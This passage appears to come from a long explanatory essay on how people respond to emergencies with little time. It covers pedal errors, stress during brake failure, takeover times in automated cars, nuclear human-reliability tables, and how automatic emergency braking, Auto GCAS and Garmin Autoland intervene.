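A recorder stores which pedal the driver pressed but not which one the driver meant to press. A driver who accelerates to avoid a truck leaves the same trace as one who hits the accelerator instead of the brake. In his thesis, which gives a slightly lower figure of 4.3 per cent, Smith checked the method on 1,143 crashes from a study that had filmed volunteers during their everyday driving. The method picked out 145 of those crashes, but when the researchers watched the videos, they found that only eight were pedal errors.

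The researchers also reviewed crashes that the method had excluded and found five more errors, bringing the total to 13, or 1.1 per cent. In one common type of false alarm, a driver waiting behind another car at a junction looked over a shoulder for traffic, assumed that the car in front had gone and accelerated into it. This was a false alarm because the driver pressed the intended pedal.

If the recorder method were right as rarely in the national data, its 4.3 per cent would fall to about 0.2 per cent, the figure from the old searches. Smith warns against that calculation because the filmed errors were much milder. They began at a median speed of 5.7 km/h, and none led to a crash serious enough for the national data, which covered only crashes where at least one vehicle needed towing. He is certain about one group of the recorded cases, the 0.4 per cent of weighted crashes in which the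 driver pressed both pedals at once, because he considers that a mistake whatever the driver intended. The true share is probably between 0.4 per cent and a few per cent, depending on whether a bump in a car park counts as a crash.

Toyota funded the work. By 2019 the company had settled more than 500 claims about cars that allegedly accelerated by themselves, so it has an interest in evidence of driver error. Smith acknowledges that mechanical faults, such as pedals that stick or catch on floor mats, have caused some of these incidents. His video check also lowered the figure from the recorder data, which is a reason to trust him.

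The psychologist Richard Schmidt proposed an explanation for the error in 1989. The driver correctly decides to brake, but the foot lands slightly to one side and hits the accelerator, much as a good darts player sometimes misses. Faster and more forceful movements are less accurate. The driver feels a pedal underfoot, which matches the brain's command to press the brake, and so believes the car is braking. When the car surges forward, the driver's natural response is to press harder.

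This helps to explain why some drivers do not correct the mistake. In 2003, a driver in Santa Monica, California, kept his foot on the accelerator for about ten seconds and drove more than 200 metres through a farmers' market. In one of Smith's videos, an older driver drove over a kerb while parking, pressed the accelerator again and reached for the ignition to switch off the engine, apparently convinced that the car was at fault. The driver never touched the brake before hitting a parked pickup truck.

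When Schmidt reviewed crashes in North Carolina in 1997, he found that pedal errors happened more often when drivers were in no hurry, although his theory implies that most should happen in emergencies, when people move their feet fastest. British data suggest the same pattern. In *Pedal Misapplication Study*, Ekambaram, Frox and colleagues (2023) examined 43 such crashes for the Department for Transport, and about 49 per cent happened as the driver was starting up. In those cases the emergency resulted from the mistake and cannot have caused it. Stress may still prolong the error, because a frightened driver concentrates on the wall ahead and is unlikely to think about which pedal they are pressing.

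Age is the clearest risk factor. In Smith's North Carolina data, drivers over 74 made up 7 per cent of drivers in all crashes but 18 per cent of those who had pressed the wrong pedal. In an earlier simulator study by Freund and colleagues of drivers aged 65 to 89, those who did badly on tests of planning and self-control were about ten times as likely to make the error. Learners and people in an unfamiliar car also seem to be at higher risk. In the national survey, investigators judged nearly a quarter of the drivers who had pressed the wrong pedal to be tired, and a similar share to be inattentive, compared with about a tenth of all drivers in crashes.

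Women outnumber men in the cases that researchers found by searching reports, but men are less likely to admit the mistake, and the recorder method identified mostly men. Ekambaram and colleagues also list hesitant braking, a poorly placed foot and pedals of nearly the same height as factors. Several of these factors are reasons to change the pedals or help drivers with their fitness to drive, although carmakers also offer systems that suppress the unwanted acceleration.

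### How much of this is stress?

Few researchers have measured drivers' stress and performance in the same emergency. Jamson and Smith did so in *Drivers' Perception of and Response to Brake Failure*, with 48 drivers on a test track. Each driver approached a traffic light at 40 mph, and on some laps it turned red when the car was 58 metres away. After each driver had stopped twice with normal brakes, the researchers disabled part of the braking system. One fault made the pedal stiff, so that it needed about ten times the usual effort, and the other made it feel spongy and give only half the usual braking.

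Sensors recorded the drivers' heart rate and the electrical activity of their skin, which changes with sweating. Both rose more in drivers who failed to stop at the line. With the stiff pedal, the average rise in heart rate was about a third larger among those who failed, and with the spongy pedal it was nearly twice as large. Jamson and Smith concluded that the least stressed drivers stopped best.

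The study's measurements are consistent with its conclusion that stress weakens braking, but they do not establish it. The study compared the five seconds before the light changed with the five seconds of the stop itself, so the higher heart rate may be a result of weak braking rather than its cause. A driver who sees the line approaching and feels that the car is not slowing has good reason to be alarmed. Pushing a stiff pedal as hard as possible also raises the heart rate, even without fear. The drivers also varied widely, and the test statistics in the paper do not match the probability values beside them.

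Jamson and Smith had another explanation. Reports of real accidents suggested that after a partial brake failure, drivers did not use even the considerable braking power that remained. Because the pedal felt wrong, they seem to have assumed that the brakes had failed completely, a mistake that a perfectly calm driver could also make.

A second experiment, in a simulator, partly supports that reading. Drivers stopped better when a light and a sound had warned them of the fault about 30 seconds in advance. The researchers think the warning roused the drivers and that this helped them, so a raised heart rate is not always a sign of impairment. Drivers also stopped better when the brakes needed less effort after the failure. The researchers recommended changing the car to make failures easier to handle.

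Crash reports add only anecdotes about stress. Some of the drivers in Smith's cases who had pressed the wrong pedal were upset about a funeral, a sick friend or a relative who had nearly drowned. They were already distressed when they got into the car, which is different from panicking at a sudden danger. Other reports mention a car pulling out or an animal in the road, but they don't show whether the driver was frightened or just moved a foot too quickly.

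Investigators for the US National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey, which NHTSA reported to Congress in 2008, could record panic or freezing as the "critical reason" for a crash. They classed it as a performance error, along with overcorrecting and poor steering control. Performance errors together made up only about a tenth of the critical reasons assigned to drivers, so panic and freezing must account for less than that.

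The critical reason is the immediate reason for the event that made the crash imminent, so it leaves out how the driver responded afterwards. If a driver looks at a phone, looks up to find a stationary van ahead and freezes, the investigator records inattention as the critical reason. Panic would count only if it had created the danger. The survey therefore cannot show how often drivers freeze, or fail in other ways, in the seconds when a machine might intervene.

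The popular claim that human error causes 94 per cent of crashes comes from the same survey. In a short 2015 summary, NHTSA assigned the critical reason to the driver in 94 per cent of cases, to the vehicle in about 2 per cent and to the surroundings in about 2 per cent. It warned that the critical reason is neither the cause of the crash nor a finding of fault. Investigators could assign only one critical reason to each crash, so a badly designed junction or worn tyres are not counted if the driver also made a mistake. Advocates of automated driving have nevertheless quoted the figure as though replacing the driver would prevent 94 per cent of crashes, which would also require the automated system to make no mistakes.

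The figure is even weaker evidence about stress. In the 2015 summary, about 41 per cent of the reasons assigned to drivers were recognition errors, such as not looking, and about 33 per cent were decision errors, such as driving too fast for the conditions. Drivers typically make both kinds of error before they notice any danger.

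## Working out whether a person has time to decide

If a person could not respond to an emergency in time, it makes little difference how calm or well trained they are, so it makes sense to check whether they would have time before asking how well they would handle it.

The time budget is the time between the first usable sign of danger and the last moment when action can still prevent harm. It ends before the harm would occur, because actions take time to work. A car needs tens of metres to stop, and an aircraft keeps sinking for a moment after the pilot pulls up.

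1. Find the first usable sign. A sign is usable once the person can perceive it and tell it apart from ordinary events. In the experiment by Johnson and colleagues, the oncoming car left its lane 5.15 seconds before it would have hit the driver, but at first it may have looked like any car that wanders a little, so the usable sign probably came later.
2. Work out when the harm would happen if nobody acted, and subtract the time that the action needs to take effect.
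3. Compare what remains with the slow end of the range of human response times, counting everything from noticing the sign to moving a hand or foot.

The time allowed for a person to respond should be longer than the median response time, because half of all people take longer than the median. How much longer depends on the harm. If a designer allows the time within which 95 per cent of people respond, one person in twenty will still be late, which may be tolerable when the risk is a scraped bumper but not when it is hitting a pedestrian. The response times should also come from people who did not expect the emergency, since volunteers who are waiting for an alarm respond faster than drivers whose minds are on something else.

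### A car, an obstacle and 50 metres

Suppose a car is travelling at 45 mph (20.1 metres a second), the speed in the 2010 brake test by Fitch and colleagues, when a stationary obstacle appears 50 metres ahead. The distance the car needs to stop is the distance it covers before the brakes come on plus the distance it covers while braking:

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

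If the stopping distance is more than 50 metres, the car hits the obstacle. Provided the brakes come on before then, it hits at this speed:

impact speed = √(speed² − 2 × deceleration × distance left when braking starts)

Engineers often express deceleration as a multiple of g, the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²). On a dry road with good tyres, a car can brake at about 0.9 g. Braking at 0.5 g is firm but well below that limit.

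| Who brakes | Delay | Deceleration | Stopping distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 1.5 s | 0.5 g | 71 m | Hits at about 32 mph (52 km/h) |
| Driver | 1.5 s | 0.9 g | 53 m | Hits at about 17 mph (27 km/h) |
| Machine | 0.3 s | 0.9 g | 29 m | Stops with 21 m to spare |

On the same figures, the car would reach the obstacle in 2.49 seconds without braking. Stopping at 0.9 g takes 23 metres, which the car would cover in 1.14 seconds at its original speed, so the driver has 1.35 seconds to respond. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds needs only three more metres to stop, but still hits the obstacle at 17 mph, because a braking car loses much of its speed in the last few metres.

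For a driver who will brake at only 0.5 g, the time available to start braking falls to 0.43 seconds, which is too short for almost anyone. Braking at 0.5 g instead of 0.9 g adds 18 metres to the stopping distance here, nearly as much as the 20 metres added by each second of delay. A machine that only strengthens the driver's braking could therefore save nearly as much distance as one that brakes a second sooner, provided the driver presses the pedal.

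The 1.5-second delay is a working assumption that Fitch and colleagues use in a similar calculation, not a measured value for slow drivers. A cautious designer would choose a longer one. If the driver takes one second more, the car hits the obstacle still at 45 mph, before the driver has touched the brake.

The calculation also assumes that the road is dry, the obstacle does not move, nobody steers and the brakes reach full force at once. The machine's 0.3 seconds is illustrative and does not describe any particular car.

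The most important assumption is that driver and machine detect the obstacle at the same moment. The machine can detect it about one second later than the driver and still stop in time, but if it is 1.2 seconds later, it does no better than the driver who brakes at 0.9 g. A camera with a trained model might take that much longer to recognise an overturned trailer, or might never recognise it. A driver who is looking in the mirror when the obstacle appears, however, may detect it a second later than the machine.

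With so little time, nobody can check the machine's reading before it acts. Suppose that after 0.3 seconds the machine asked the driver to confirm the danger, and the driver took 1.5 seconds to press a button. Even with full braking from then on, the car would hit the obstacle at about 28 mph, much faster than if the driver had ignored the question and braked hard.

Drivers have more time to decide at lower speeds. At 30 mph, the same 50 metres would give a driver who brakes at 0.9 g about 3 seconds to respond, more than twice as long as at 45 mph. On some roads, a lower speed limit may be a better remedy than quicker reactions or automated intervention.

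### Handing control back to a driver

Designers of automated cars must make the same calculation for when the car returns control to the driver. In conditionally automated driving, the car drives itself and the driver may watch a film, but must resume driving when the system issues a takeover request, which signals a situation it cannot handle.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on how long drivers need to take over from automated driving systems and how long the systems give them. It measures takeover time from the request to the driver's first conscious input, usually turning the steering wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10 per cent of its travel. Zhang and colleagues analysed 520 takeover cases from earlier research and found an average of 2.72 seconds, but the averages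 in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

Drivers have taken over faster in real cars, averaging 1.14 seconds across 1,143 takeovers recorded by four manufacturers. They were probably test drivers whose job was to watch the road, so they may have been much quicker than someone absorbed in a film would be.

Takeover times also have a long tail of slow responses that averages don't show. In an experiment by Melcher and colleagues, half of the drivers responded within 3.5 seconds, but the slowest took 6.7 seconds. Traffic makes a large difference. Young drivers in a study by Körber and colleagues took 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic, while a phone conversation added less than 0.4 seconds at any traffic level. Older drivers took about as long as younger ones.

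Researchers have recommended budgets of 5 to 15 seconds, and many experiments use 7. When Liang and colleagues subtracted the takeover times in a sample of these studies from the recommended budgets, an average of 6 seconds remained. They call this margin the takeover buffer. The driver needs it to steer or brake clear of the danger after first moving the wheel. In one experiment that compared buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds, 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions below the limit the researchers had set.

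The recommended time budgets may be too short. Nine of the studies that Liang and colleagues list compared several budgets, and six of those recommended the longest one they tried, so an even longer one might have worked better. The budgets also include braking time, because they run until the car reaches the obstacle or the end of the stretch it can handle. At 120 km/h, stopping uses up about 1.9 seconds of a seven-second budget at 0.9 g and 3.4 seconds at 0.5 g. A driver who has to stop for an obstacle therefore has 5.1 or 3.6 seconds to respond, and the slowest driver in the experiment by Melcher and colleagues would have been too late in both cases.

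Drivers respond sooner when they have less time, which can make a short time limit look sufficient. In an experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers took an average of 2.10 seconds to respond when they had five seconds, and 2.89 when they had seven. But drivers in a hurry may overreact or crash, and even with seven seconds, the drivers in that experiment had a poor understanding of their surroundings.

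Too much warning also has drawbacks, because a driver who sees nothing wrong may think an early request is a false alarm. Liang and colleagues hypothesize that outcomes improve as the time budget grows, then slowly get worse. They leave this for others to test and do not say which time budget gives the best outcomes.

They propose that the car predict how long a particular driver will need and add a buffer. The prediction might use statistical or learned models, with data on traffic, the driver's gaze and perhaps heart rate. But Liang and colleagues rate the evidence on gaze and heart rate as still emerging, and a wrong prediction would do most harm to a driver who is slower than predicted. Until such predictions are reliable, the time budget has to suit slow drivers.

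A takeover request with only seconds left recreates the problem that automation should have solved, because the driver may not have time to respond. If an automated car travelling at 45 mph detects an obstacle at 50 metres and asks the driver to take over, it will hit the obstacle after 2.49 seconds, slightly before the average driver in the analysis by Zhang and colleagues would have made any input. The driver is also worse off than someone who had been driving all along. They have to look up, work out what is happening and choose a response to a situation the car could not handle, perhaps while startled by the alarm.

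A takeover request should count as a safeguard only if slow drivers can respond to it in time. Otherwise, the car has to keep braking or stop on its own while it signals for help. In some designs, authority shifts from the person to the machine as time runs out.

### When there are minutes

More time does not always lead to a better decision. *Reliability or ethics* (Söffker and Shyshova, 2025) describes an experiment in which people had to recognise objects in road traffic within a time limit. Their error rate was 20 per cent with a limit of five seconds, 15 per cent with limits of six or eight, and 38 per cent with a limit of ten. Söffker and Shyshova take this as a sign that people can have too much time, although differences between the participants or the images could also explain it.

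The experiment also bears on whether people can usefully check a machine within seconds. In one part, a neural network trained on 15,000 road images marked the objects first, and people then confirmed or corrected its answers. They made 882 corrections in 3,390 decisions, and in 386 of those the final answer was wrong. Söffker and Shyshova report an error rate of 11 per cent for the network alone, but they derived that figure from its average precision, a different measure from the share of wrong answers that people gave. The paper's tables are also inconsistent about whether it is better for the person or the network to judge first. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the machine should decide alone, though it shows that a quick human check can introduce errors as well as remove them.

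Nuclear plants differ from driving even more, because many of their emergencies develop over minutes or hours. Analysts there have long used human-reliability analysis to estimate how likely operators are to fail, so that they can include human error in the calculated risk of an accident. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) presented the best-known method in draft, and the final version followed in 1983.

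*The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) gives the handbook's values for a control-room crew that has to diagnose an abnormal event. The analyst assumes that a crew with only one minute will fail (a probability of 1.0). The probability of failure is 0.01 with 30 minutes and 0.001 with an hour.

SPAR-H is a simpler method developed from the handbook. The analyst starts with a 0.01 probability that the crew will get the diagnosis wrong, then multiplies it by factors for time, stress, training and other conditions. Kelly and Boring (2009) reproduce the SPAR-H worksheet in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Boring and Blackman explain which times in the handbook SPAR-H's time categories represent.

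| Time for diagnosis | SPAR-H category | Multiplier | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Inadequate | None (failure assumed) | 1.0 |
| 20 minutes | Barely adequate | 10 | 0.1 |
| 30 minutes | Nominal | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1 hour | Extra | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 1 day | Expansive | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

High stress doubles the probability of failure and extreme stress multiplies it by five. By this method, a crew with 30 minutes and extreme stress has a 5 per cent chance of failure, while a crew with 20 minutes and ordinary stress has a 10 per cent chance. Losing those ten minutes therefore raises the chance of failure more than extreme stress does. The 1983 handbook has separate stress multipliers for carrying out actions, which rise to five for skilled operators and ten for novices.

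These numbers are less precise than they look. Many rest on expert judgement, and Boring and Blackman warn that the factors may not be independent and may not combine by multiplication. Having too little time is stressful, so an analyst who applies the multipliers for both time and stress may count the same difficulty twice.

When SPAR-H's developers first set values for stress, in the 1995 version, they used a single factor for stress, workload and complexity. They gave a highly stressed crew a 5 per cent chance of misdiagnosis with adequate time and 2 per cent with ample time. They took these values from handbook figures for crews responding to six or four alarms at once. Those figures reflect workload at least as much as fear, so the tables cannot be used to determine how much harm stress does by itself.

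Even so, the scale suggests that having minutes to decide is not always enough. Harel's overheating system, with 22.5 minutes left, falls between the rows for 20 and 30 minutes. If its fault were as hard to diagnose as those in the handbook, the operators would have a 1 to 10 per cent chance of failure, even before subtracting the time the system needs to cool down. They would do better with a drill that required no diagnosis. In SPAR-H, the starting probability of getting a simple action wrong, such as operating the wrong switch, is 0.001, a tenth of the figure for diagnosis.

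The table is not suitable for predicting how a driver will brake. According to training material from Idaho National Laboratory, developers built most of these methods for control rooms in nuclear plants running at full power, and the methods may not apply elsewhere. One principle in the material does carry over to driving. In plant fire studies, analysts give no credit for a human action if there is not enough time for it, however well trained the crew is.

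The 1983 method is still in use. Presley and Grobbelaar describe it as part of the HRA Calculator, now the standard software for this work at American nuclear utilities. The NRC has since developed IDHEAS-ECA, a method that models the different ways a person's thinking can fail. A related NRC data report treats the time a task takes as a range with uncertainty around it, not as a single figure. A designer needs the same kind of information about drivers to find the slow end of their range.

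### The half-hour rule

Nuclear engineers also have a rule of thumb that plants should be designed so that operators need not act in roughly the first half hour of an emergency. Boring and Blackman call it the 30-minute rule. Operators may act sooner if they see what is wrong, but the plant must stay safe if they don't. During that time, automatic systems, which typically follow fixed rules, protect the plant. This gives the crew time to understand what is happening, much as the operators Bainbridge described came in early to get a feel for the plant before taking over.

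The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984) set formal tests for whether there was enough time to leave a safety action to the operators. If there was not, engineers had to automate the action or redesign the system. The required times were minimum values for plant design, not predictions of how fast a crew would act or targets for training.

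The evidence behind such criteria was thin at first. Researchers who reviewed an early draft, N660, for the NRC examined what data the time limits needed and proposed collecting those data from plant records and simulators.

The American Nuclear Society revised the standard in 1994 and again in 2019. The 2019 version, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants*, was reaffirmed in 2024 and is still current. Its scope has changed along with its title, and it now covers how to identify, calculate, validate, track and document the time requirements for manual actions that have a time limit. This suggests that the half hour is best treated as a starting point, and that a plant relying on a particular action should work out and test the time for that action.

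The NRC reviewed the 1994 standard for its fire guidance, which requires manual actions to be both feasible and reliable. If a plant depends on someone closing a valve by hand during a fire, it is therefore not enough to show that a good crew once did it in time.

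## Choosing how far the machine should go

When a person has too little time to respond, the machine can warn them, strengthen what they are already doing, act if they do nothing, block a harmful action, or take over the whole task. Each of these interventions leaves the person less control than the one before it. A stronger intervention can correct failures that a weaker one cannot, but it usually needs more information and does more damage when that information is wrong. The sensible choice is therefore the weakest intervention that would correct the failure in the time available.

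### What each intervention needs and what it risks

A warning suits a person who has not noticed the danger but could deal with it, such as a driver looking at a phone. The machine has to detect the danger early, but it does not have to work out the right response, because the person still chooses whether to brake, steer or carry on.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Forward collision warning systems with adaptive braking and anticipatory collision safety features* (2016) summarises a Mercedes-Benz paper on such warnings. In one part of the research, ordinary drivers in Europe, the United States, Japan and South Africa covered more than a million kilometres in cars with a radar-based warning. Drivers reacted in some way to every warning. Of those who responded by braking, 65 per cent did so within 0.4 seconds and 97 per cent within one second. These times probably make the warning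 look more useful than it was. Drivers in the experiment by Lechner and Malaterre needed about a second to brake, so many of those who braked within 0.4 seconds had probably seen the danger before the warning. Of all drivers, 44 per cent were already braking when the warning came.

A warning loud enough to reach an inattentive driver may also startle them. A strong startle reflex can last longer than the 1.35 seconds that the driver travelling at 45 mph, 50 metres from an obstacle, has to respond, so in the worst case the alarm would leave no time to act. The Mercedes-Benz drivers evidently did not freeze, but many of them were already alert. An earlier or gentler warning is less likely to startle, but an earlier one is also more likely to be false.

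A machine can correct a weak response by strengthening the person's action. It needs to establish only that the person has begun the right action and that more of it is needed. Brake assist infers this from the pedal alone, while later systems also monitor the road. Euro NCAP's *Mercedes-Benz Collision Prevention Assist* (2011) describes one that monitors about 80 metres of road with radar, calculates the probability of a collision and warns the driver when that probability passes a set limit. If the driver then brakes, the system adds only the force needed to stop the car in time, so that cars behind can stop too. It does not apply the brakes if the driver doesn't.

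That dependence on the driver limits the harm from a radar error, because the car brakes only if the driver has already decided to. But the system can still turn a light touch on the brake into a hard stop, and it does not help a driver who freezes. The U.S. Department of Transportation also summarises a simulator test of 110 ordinary drivers, in which those using brake assist with radar and a warning had 75 per cent fewer accidents than those using conventional brake assist. The test does not separate the benefit of the added force from that of the warning, and Mercedes-Benz sells both.

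Strengthening a person's input also helps only if the person has chosen the right action. On Air France 447, a machine that amplified the pilot's input would have pulled the nose up further.

A machine that acts when a person does not can help whether that person is frightened, distracted or unconscious. But it must detect the danger reliably, choose the response itself, and allow for the possibility that the person is about to act or has good reason to wait. Needless braking endangers the car behind, and even justified braking may prevent the driver from avoiding the danger in their own way, as it might have done in the experiment by Johnson and colleagues.

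To correct a wrong action, the machine has to block or outweigh it. This is easiest when the action is wrong in almost any circumstances, such as giving two aircraft the same block of airspace, which Fitts and colleagues wanted equipment to make impossible. It is harder when the action is a mistake in some situations and a way out of danger in others. A car that cuts engine power when the driver floors the accelerator towards a wall may save someone who has hit the wrong pedal, but the same rule could strand a driver trying to break through a lowered barrier to get off a railway crossing. The machine therefore needs information about the surroundings and some evidence of what the person intends, and evidence of intent is usually much harder to get.

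Taking over the whole task is appropriate when the person cannot continue. The machine then needs everything the person would have needed, including a destination, a route and a way to stop safely at the end. It may not be able to hand the task back if it runs into difficulty. If the person was coping, the machine may replace a better pilot or driver and prevent them from doing things it cannot do.

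The interventions are ordered by how much control the person loses, not by how violent they are. Full emergency braking throws everyone forward, while blocking an accelerator may hardly be noticeable. Many systems combine several interventions.

### How automatic emergency braking works

AEB combines three of them. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* requires a warning, automatic braking and added braking force. A typical system repeats the following steps many times a second.

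1. It detects objects. A radar measures how far away something is from the time its signal takes to return, and how fast the gap is closing from the change in the signal's frequency. A camera with a trained model indicates whether the object is a car, a cyclist or a pedestrian. Snow, mud or leaves on a sensor can degrade detection.
2. It tracks them. Software matches each new detection with earlier ones, which filters out brief false echoes and gives an estimate of where the object is heading. A pedestrian who has just stepped out from behind a van has no track yet, so the estimate takes a moment to become reliable.
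3. It estimates the threat. Software predicts the path of the car and the object, and if they meet, calculates how urgent the situation is.
4. It warns the driver, usually with a sound and a light. Some early systems also tugged at the seat belt.
5. It brakes partially if the danger grows and the driver has not responded.
6. It brakes fully when a collision is otherwise unavoidable or nearly so.

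Not every car has all six steps, and some go straight from the warning to hard braking. Learned perception applies mainly to the first step.

One common measure of urgency is time to collision. Another is the deceleration the car would need to avoid a collision with an object that is standing still or moving steadily:

required deceleration = closing speed² / (2 × distance)

The car travelling at 45 mph towards a stationary obstacle 50 metres ahead must decelerate at 0.41 g to stop in time, which most drivers can manage. At 23 metres, the required deceleration reaches the car's limit of 0.9 g. Any closer, and braking can only reduce the speed of impact.

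Partial braking gives the machine time to confirm a danger ahead, with less risk of hitting it than if the car waited to brake. Suppose the same car starts braking at 0.4 g from 30 metres away, holds that for 0.6 seconds while the software checks the track, and then brakes at 0.9 g. It stops just under a metre short of the obstacle. If it does not brake during the check, it hits the obstacle at about 21 mph (34 km/h). If the obstacle turns out to be a false echo, partial braking has slowed the car by only about 5 mph, so a driver behind has a good chance of avoiding a collision. These figures are illustrative and ignore the time the brakes take to build up force.

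The driver's actions can change the response at any step. If the driver brakes, the system may cancel the warning, as some early Volvos did, or add force if the braking is too weak. If the driver steers sharply or presses the accelerator hard, many systems stop braking or do not start. The driver can also override Collision Prevention Assist by taking evasive action other than braking.

Giving way to steering makes sense because a driver can sometimes steer around an obstacle when it is too late to stop. Suppose the driver has to move two metres sideways and the tyres allow a sideways acceleration of 0.7 g. This takes about 0.8 seconds, not counting the time to turn the wheel. At 45 mph, full braking has to start 1.14 seconds before impact, so the driver can still steer clear for a short while after that point. At 20 mph, full braking can start as late as half a second before impact, so the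 driver can still stop after it is too late to steer clear.

A driver who has seen a gap and one who has jerked the wheel in fright may produce the same steering signal, and a deliberate press of the accelerator may produce the same signal as a mistaken one. An override that protects a driver who understands the situation better than the machine does can therefore also switch off help for a driver who is panicking.

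### Auto GCAS: waiting until the last moment

Auto GCAS, the fixed-rule system on some American fighter aircraft, also acts when the pilot does not, but it has an easier perception task than automatic emergency braking (AEB), which must detect pedestrians stepping into the road. Terrain stays still, and engineers can store its shape in advance.

According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system's prediction accounts for the aircraft's performance and its path over the terrain map. At the last moment when recovery is possible, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It returns control to the pilot once the flight path is clear of the terrain. The pilot can override the manoeuvre.

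A simplified calculation shows what "the last moment" means. Take a fighter diving at 200 metres a second towards flat ground. If it needs one second to roll level, it keeps descending for that second. Of the 5 g pull, roughly 4 g is left to bend the flight path upwards after allowing for gravity, so the path follows a circle with this radius:

radius = speed² / (4 × g) ≈ 1,020 metres

height lost in the pull-up = radius × (1 − cosine of the dive angle)

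In a 30-degree dive, the aircraft loses 100 metres during the roll and about 140 during the pull-up, so the system must start the recovery at 240 metres, 2.4 seconds before impact. In a 60-degree dive, it must start at about 680 metres, 3.9 seconds before impact. A real system must also allow for uneven ground, changes in speed and errors in the map. A fixed intervention height would not be useful, because the limit depends on how the aircraft is flying.

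Waiting this long reflects the designers' priorities, which they have generally given as doing no harm, not getting in the pilot's way and preventing collisions, in that order. Preventing collisions comes last because fighter pilots often fly low and dive on purpose, and they would distrust or switch off a system that kept pulling them out of deliberate manoeuvres. According to Air Combat Command, a researcher named Mapes helped to win the Air Force's approval by arguing that the technology addressed more than three quarters of deaths in fighter aircraft and also preserved the aircraft's combat capability. But waiting leaves little room for error once the recovery begins.

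The case for Auto GCAS rested on crashes in which pilots flew aircraft that were still under control into the ground, not on panic. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* lists the causes as loss of consciousness under high g-forces, spatial disorientation, fixation on a target, distraction and having too much to do. Some of these may involve stress, especially fixation and overload, but a calm pilot can also become disoriented or lose consciousness.

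Auto GCAS saved a trainee who lost consciousness during a high-speed manoeuvre while flying an F-16 with an Arizona Air National Guard squadron. The aircraft headed for the ground until the system rolled it level and began to pull up. The trainee came round during the recovery and pulled harder. Thuloweit reports in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that a trainee from the same squadron who had survived such an incident later visited the test pilots and engineers who had proved the system. A warning could not have helped while the trainee was unconscious, and the trainee was taking no action that the machine could strengthen. But the trainee could fly again within seconds, so the machine did not have to take over the whole flight.

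Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, and the company's Israeli chief executive gives the same numbers as a minimum in JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The Air Force Research Laboratory's older figure is 11 pilots and 10 aircraft, so the higher count is the manufacturer's and not a current official total.

Counting saves also takes judgement, because someone has to decide whether the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. The F-22's version of the system, which works differently, activated in three incidents between 2016 and 2021. According to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*, the Air Force Safety Center counts all three as saves, while Lockheed Martin counts only one as definite.

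Despite such disputes, Auto GCAS is good evidence that a machine can rescue people who cannot act, at least where the danger is already mapped and one standard manoeuvre usually works. It is much weaker evidence about what a machine should do when a frightened driver faces traffic.

### Emergency Autoland: taking over the flight

If the only pilot of a light aircraft dies, the passengers need more than a few seconds of help. Someone or something has to find an airport and land. Emergency Autoland, made by the cockpit electronics company Garmin, does this without a pilot. It was inspired by a 1999 accident in which a Learjet with an unresponsive crew flew on for nearly four hours and then crashed, killing all six people on board, including the golfer Payne Stewart.

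Anyone on board can start Autoland by pressing a button. According to Walsh (2026), in *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*, it can also start by itself when it detects a lack of pilot interaction. If the cabin loses pressure, a separate function called Emergency Descent Mode first takes the aircraft down towards thicker air, and Autoland starts automatically if that mode stays on for long enough.

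The aviation news site The Air Current gives the most detailed account of what happens next. The autopilot and automatic throttle hold the aircraft level or make it climb to avoid terrain while the software chooses an airport. The software compares runways, wind and rain, and plans a route around high ground and bad weather. It broadcasts the plan by radio in a synthetic voice. The system then flies the approach, touches down, keeps to the centre of the runway, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines. The Air Current describes the system as deterministic, meaning that the same inputs produce the same response. It therefore belongs with the fixed-rule systems, despite the complexity of its task.

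Garmin and the regulators certified Garmin's automatic landing system on the assumption that nobody on board could fly. That let Garmin meet lower reliability standards than those for the automatic landing systems on airliners, which need two or three sets of key equipment. The reasoning is sound as long as the assumption holds. Suppose, for illustration, that a system failed in one landing out of a hundred. Passengers who had lost their only pilot would be far safer with it, but it would be a poor substitute for two healthy pilots on a clear day.

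Autoland's first use in a real emergency, on 20 December 2025, did not fit the assumption. A Beechcraft King Air B200 flying from Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet. Emergency Descent Mode and then Autoland engaged automatically. The aircraft announced "pilot incapacitation" over the radio, flew to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed safely.

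The announcement was wrong. AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) reported that neither pilot was incapacitated and that both had put on their oxygen masks immediately. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, confirmed that the pilots had chosen to leave Autoland engaged and were ready to take back control if it malfunctioned. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* quoted the reasons the company gave: cloud, mountains, active icing, an unexplained loss of pressure and the "binary (all-or-nothing)" design of the emergency systems.

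The main facts are well supported. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) quotes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, as confirming that the system had activated and the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control. But the account of what the pilots could do and why they acted as they did comes from their employer. The pilots had not spoken publicly when The Air Current wrote about the flight, and the FAA was still investigating.

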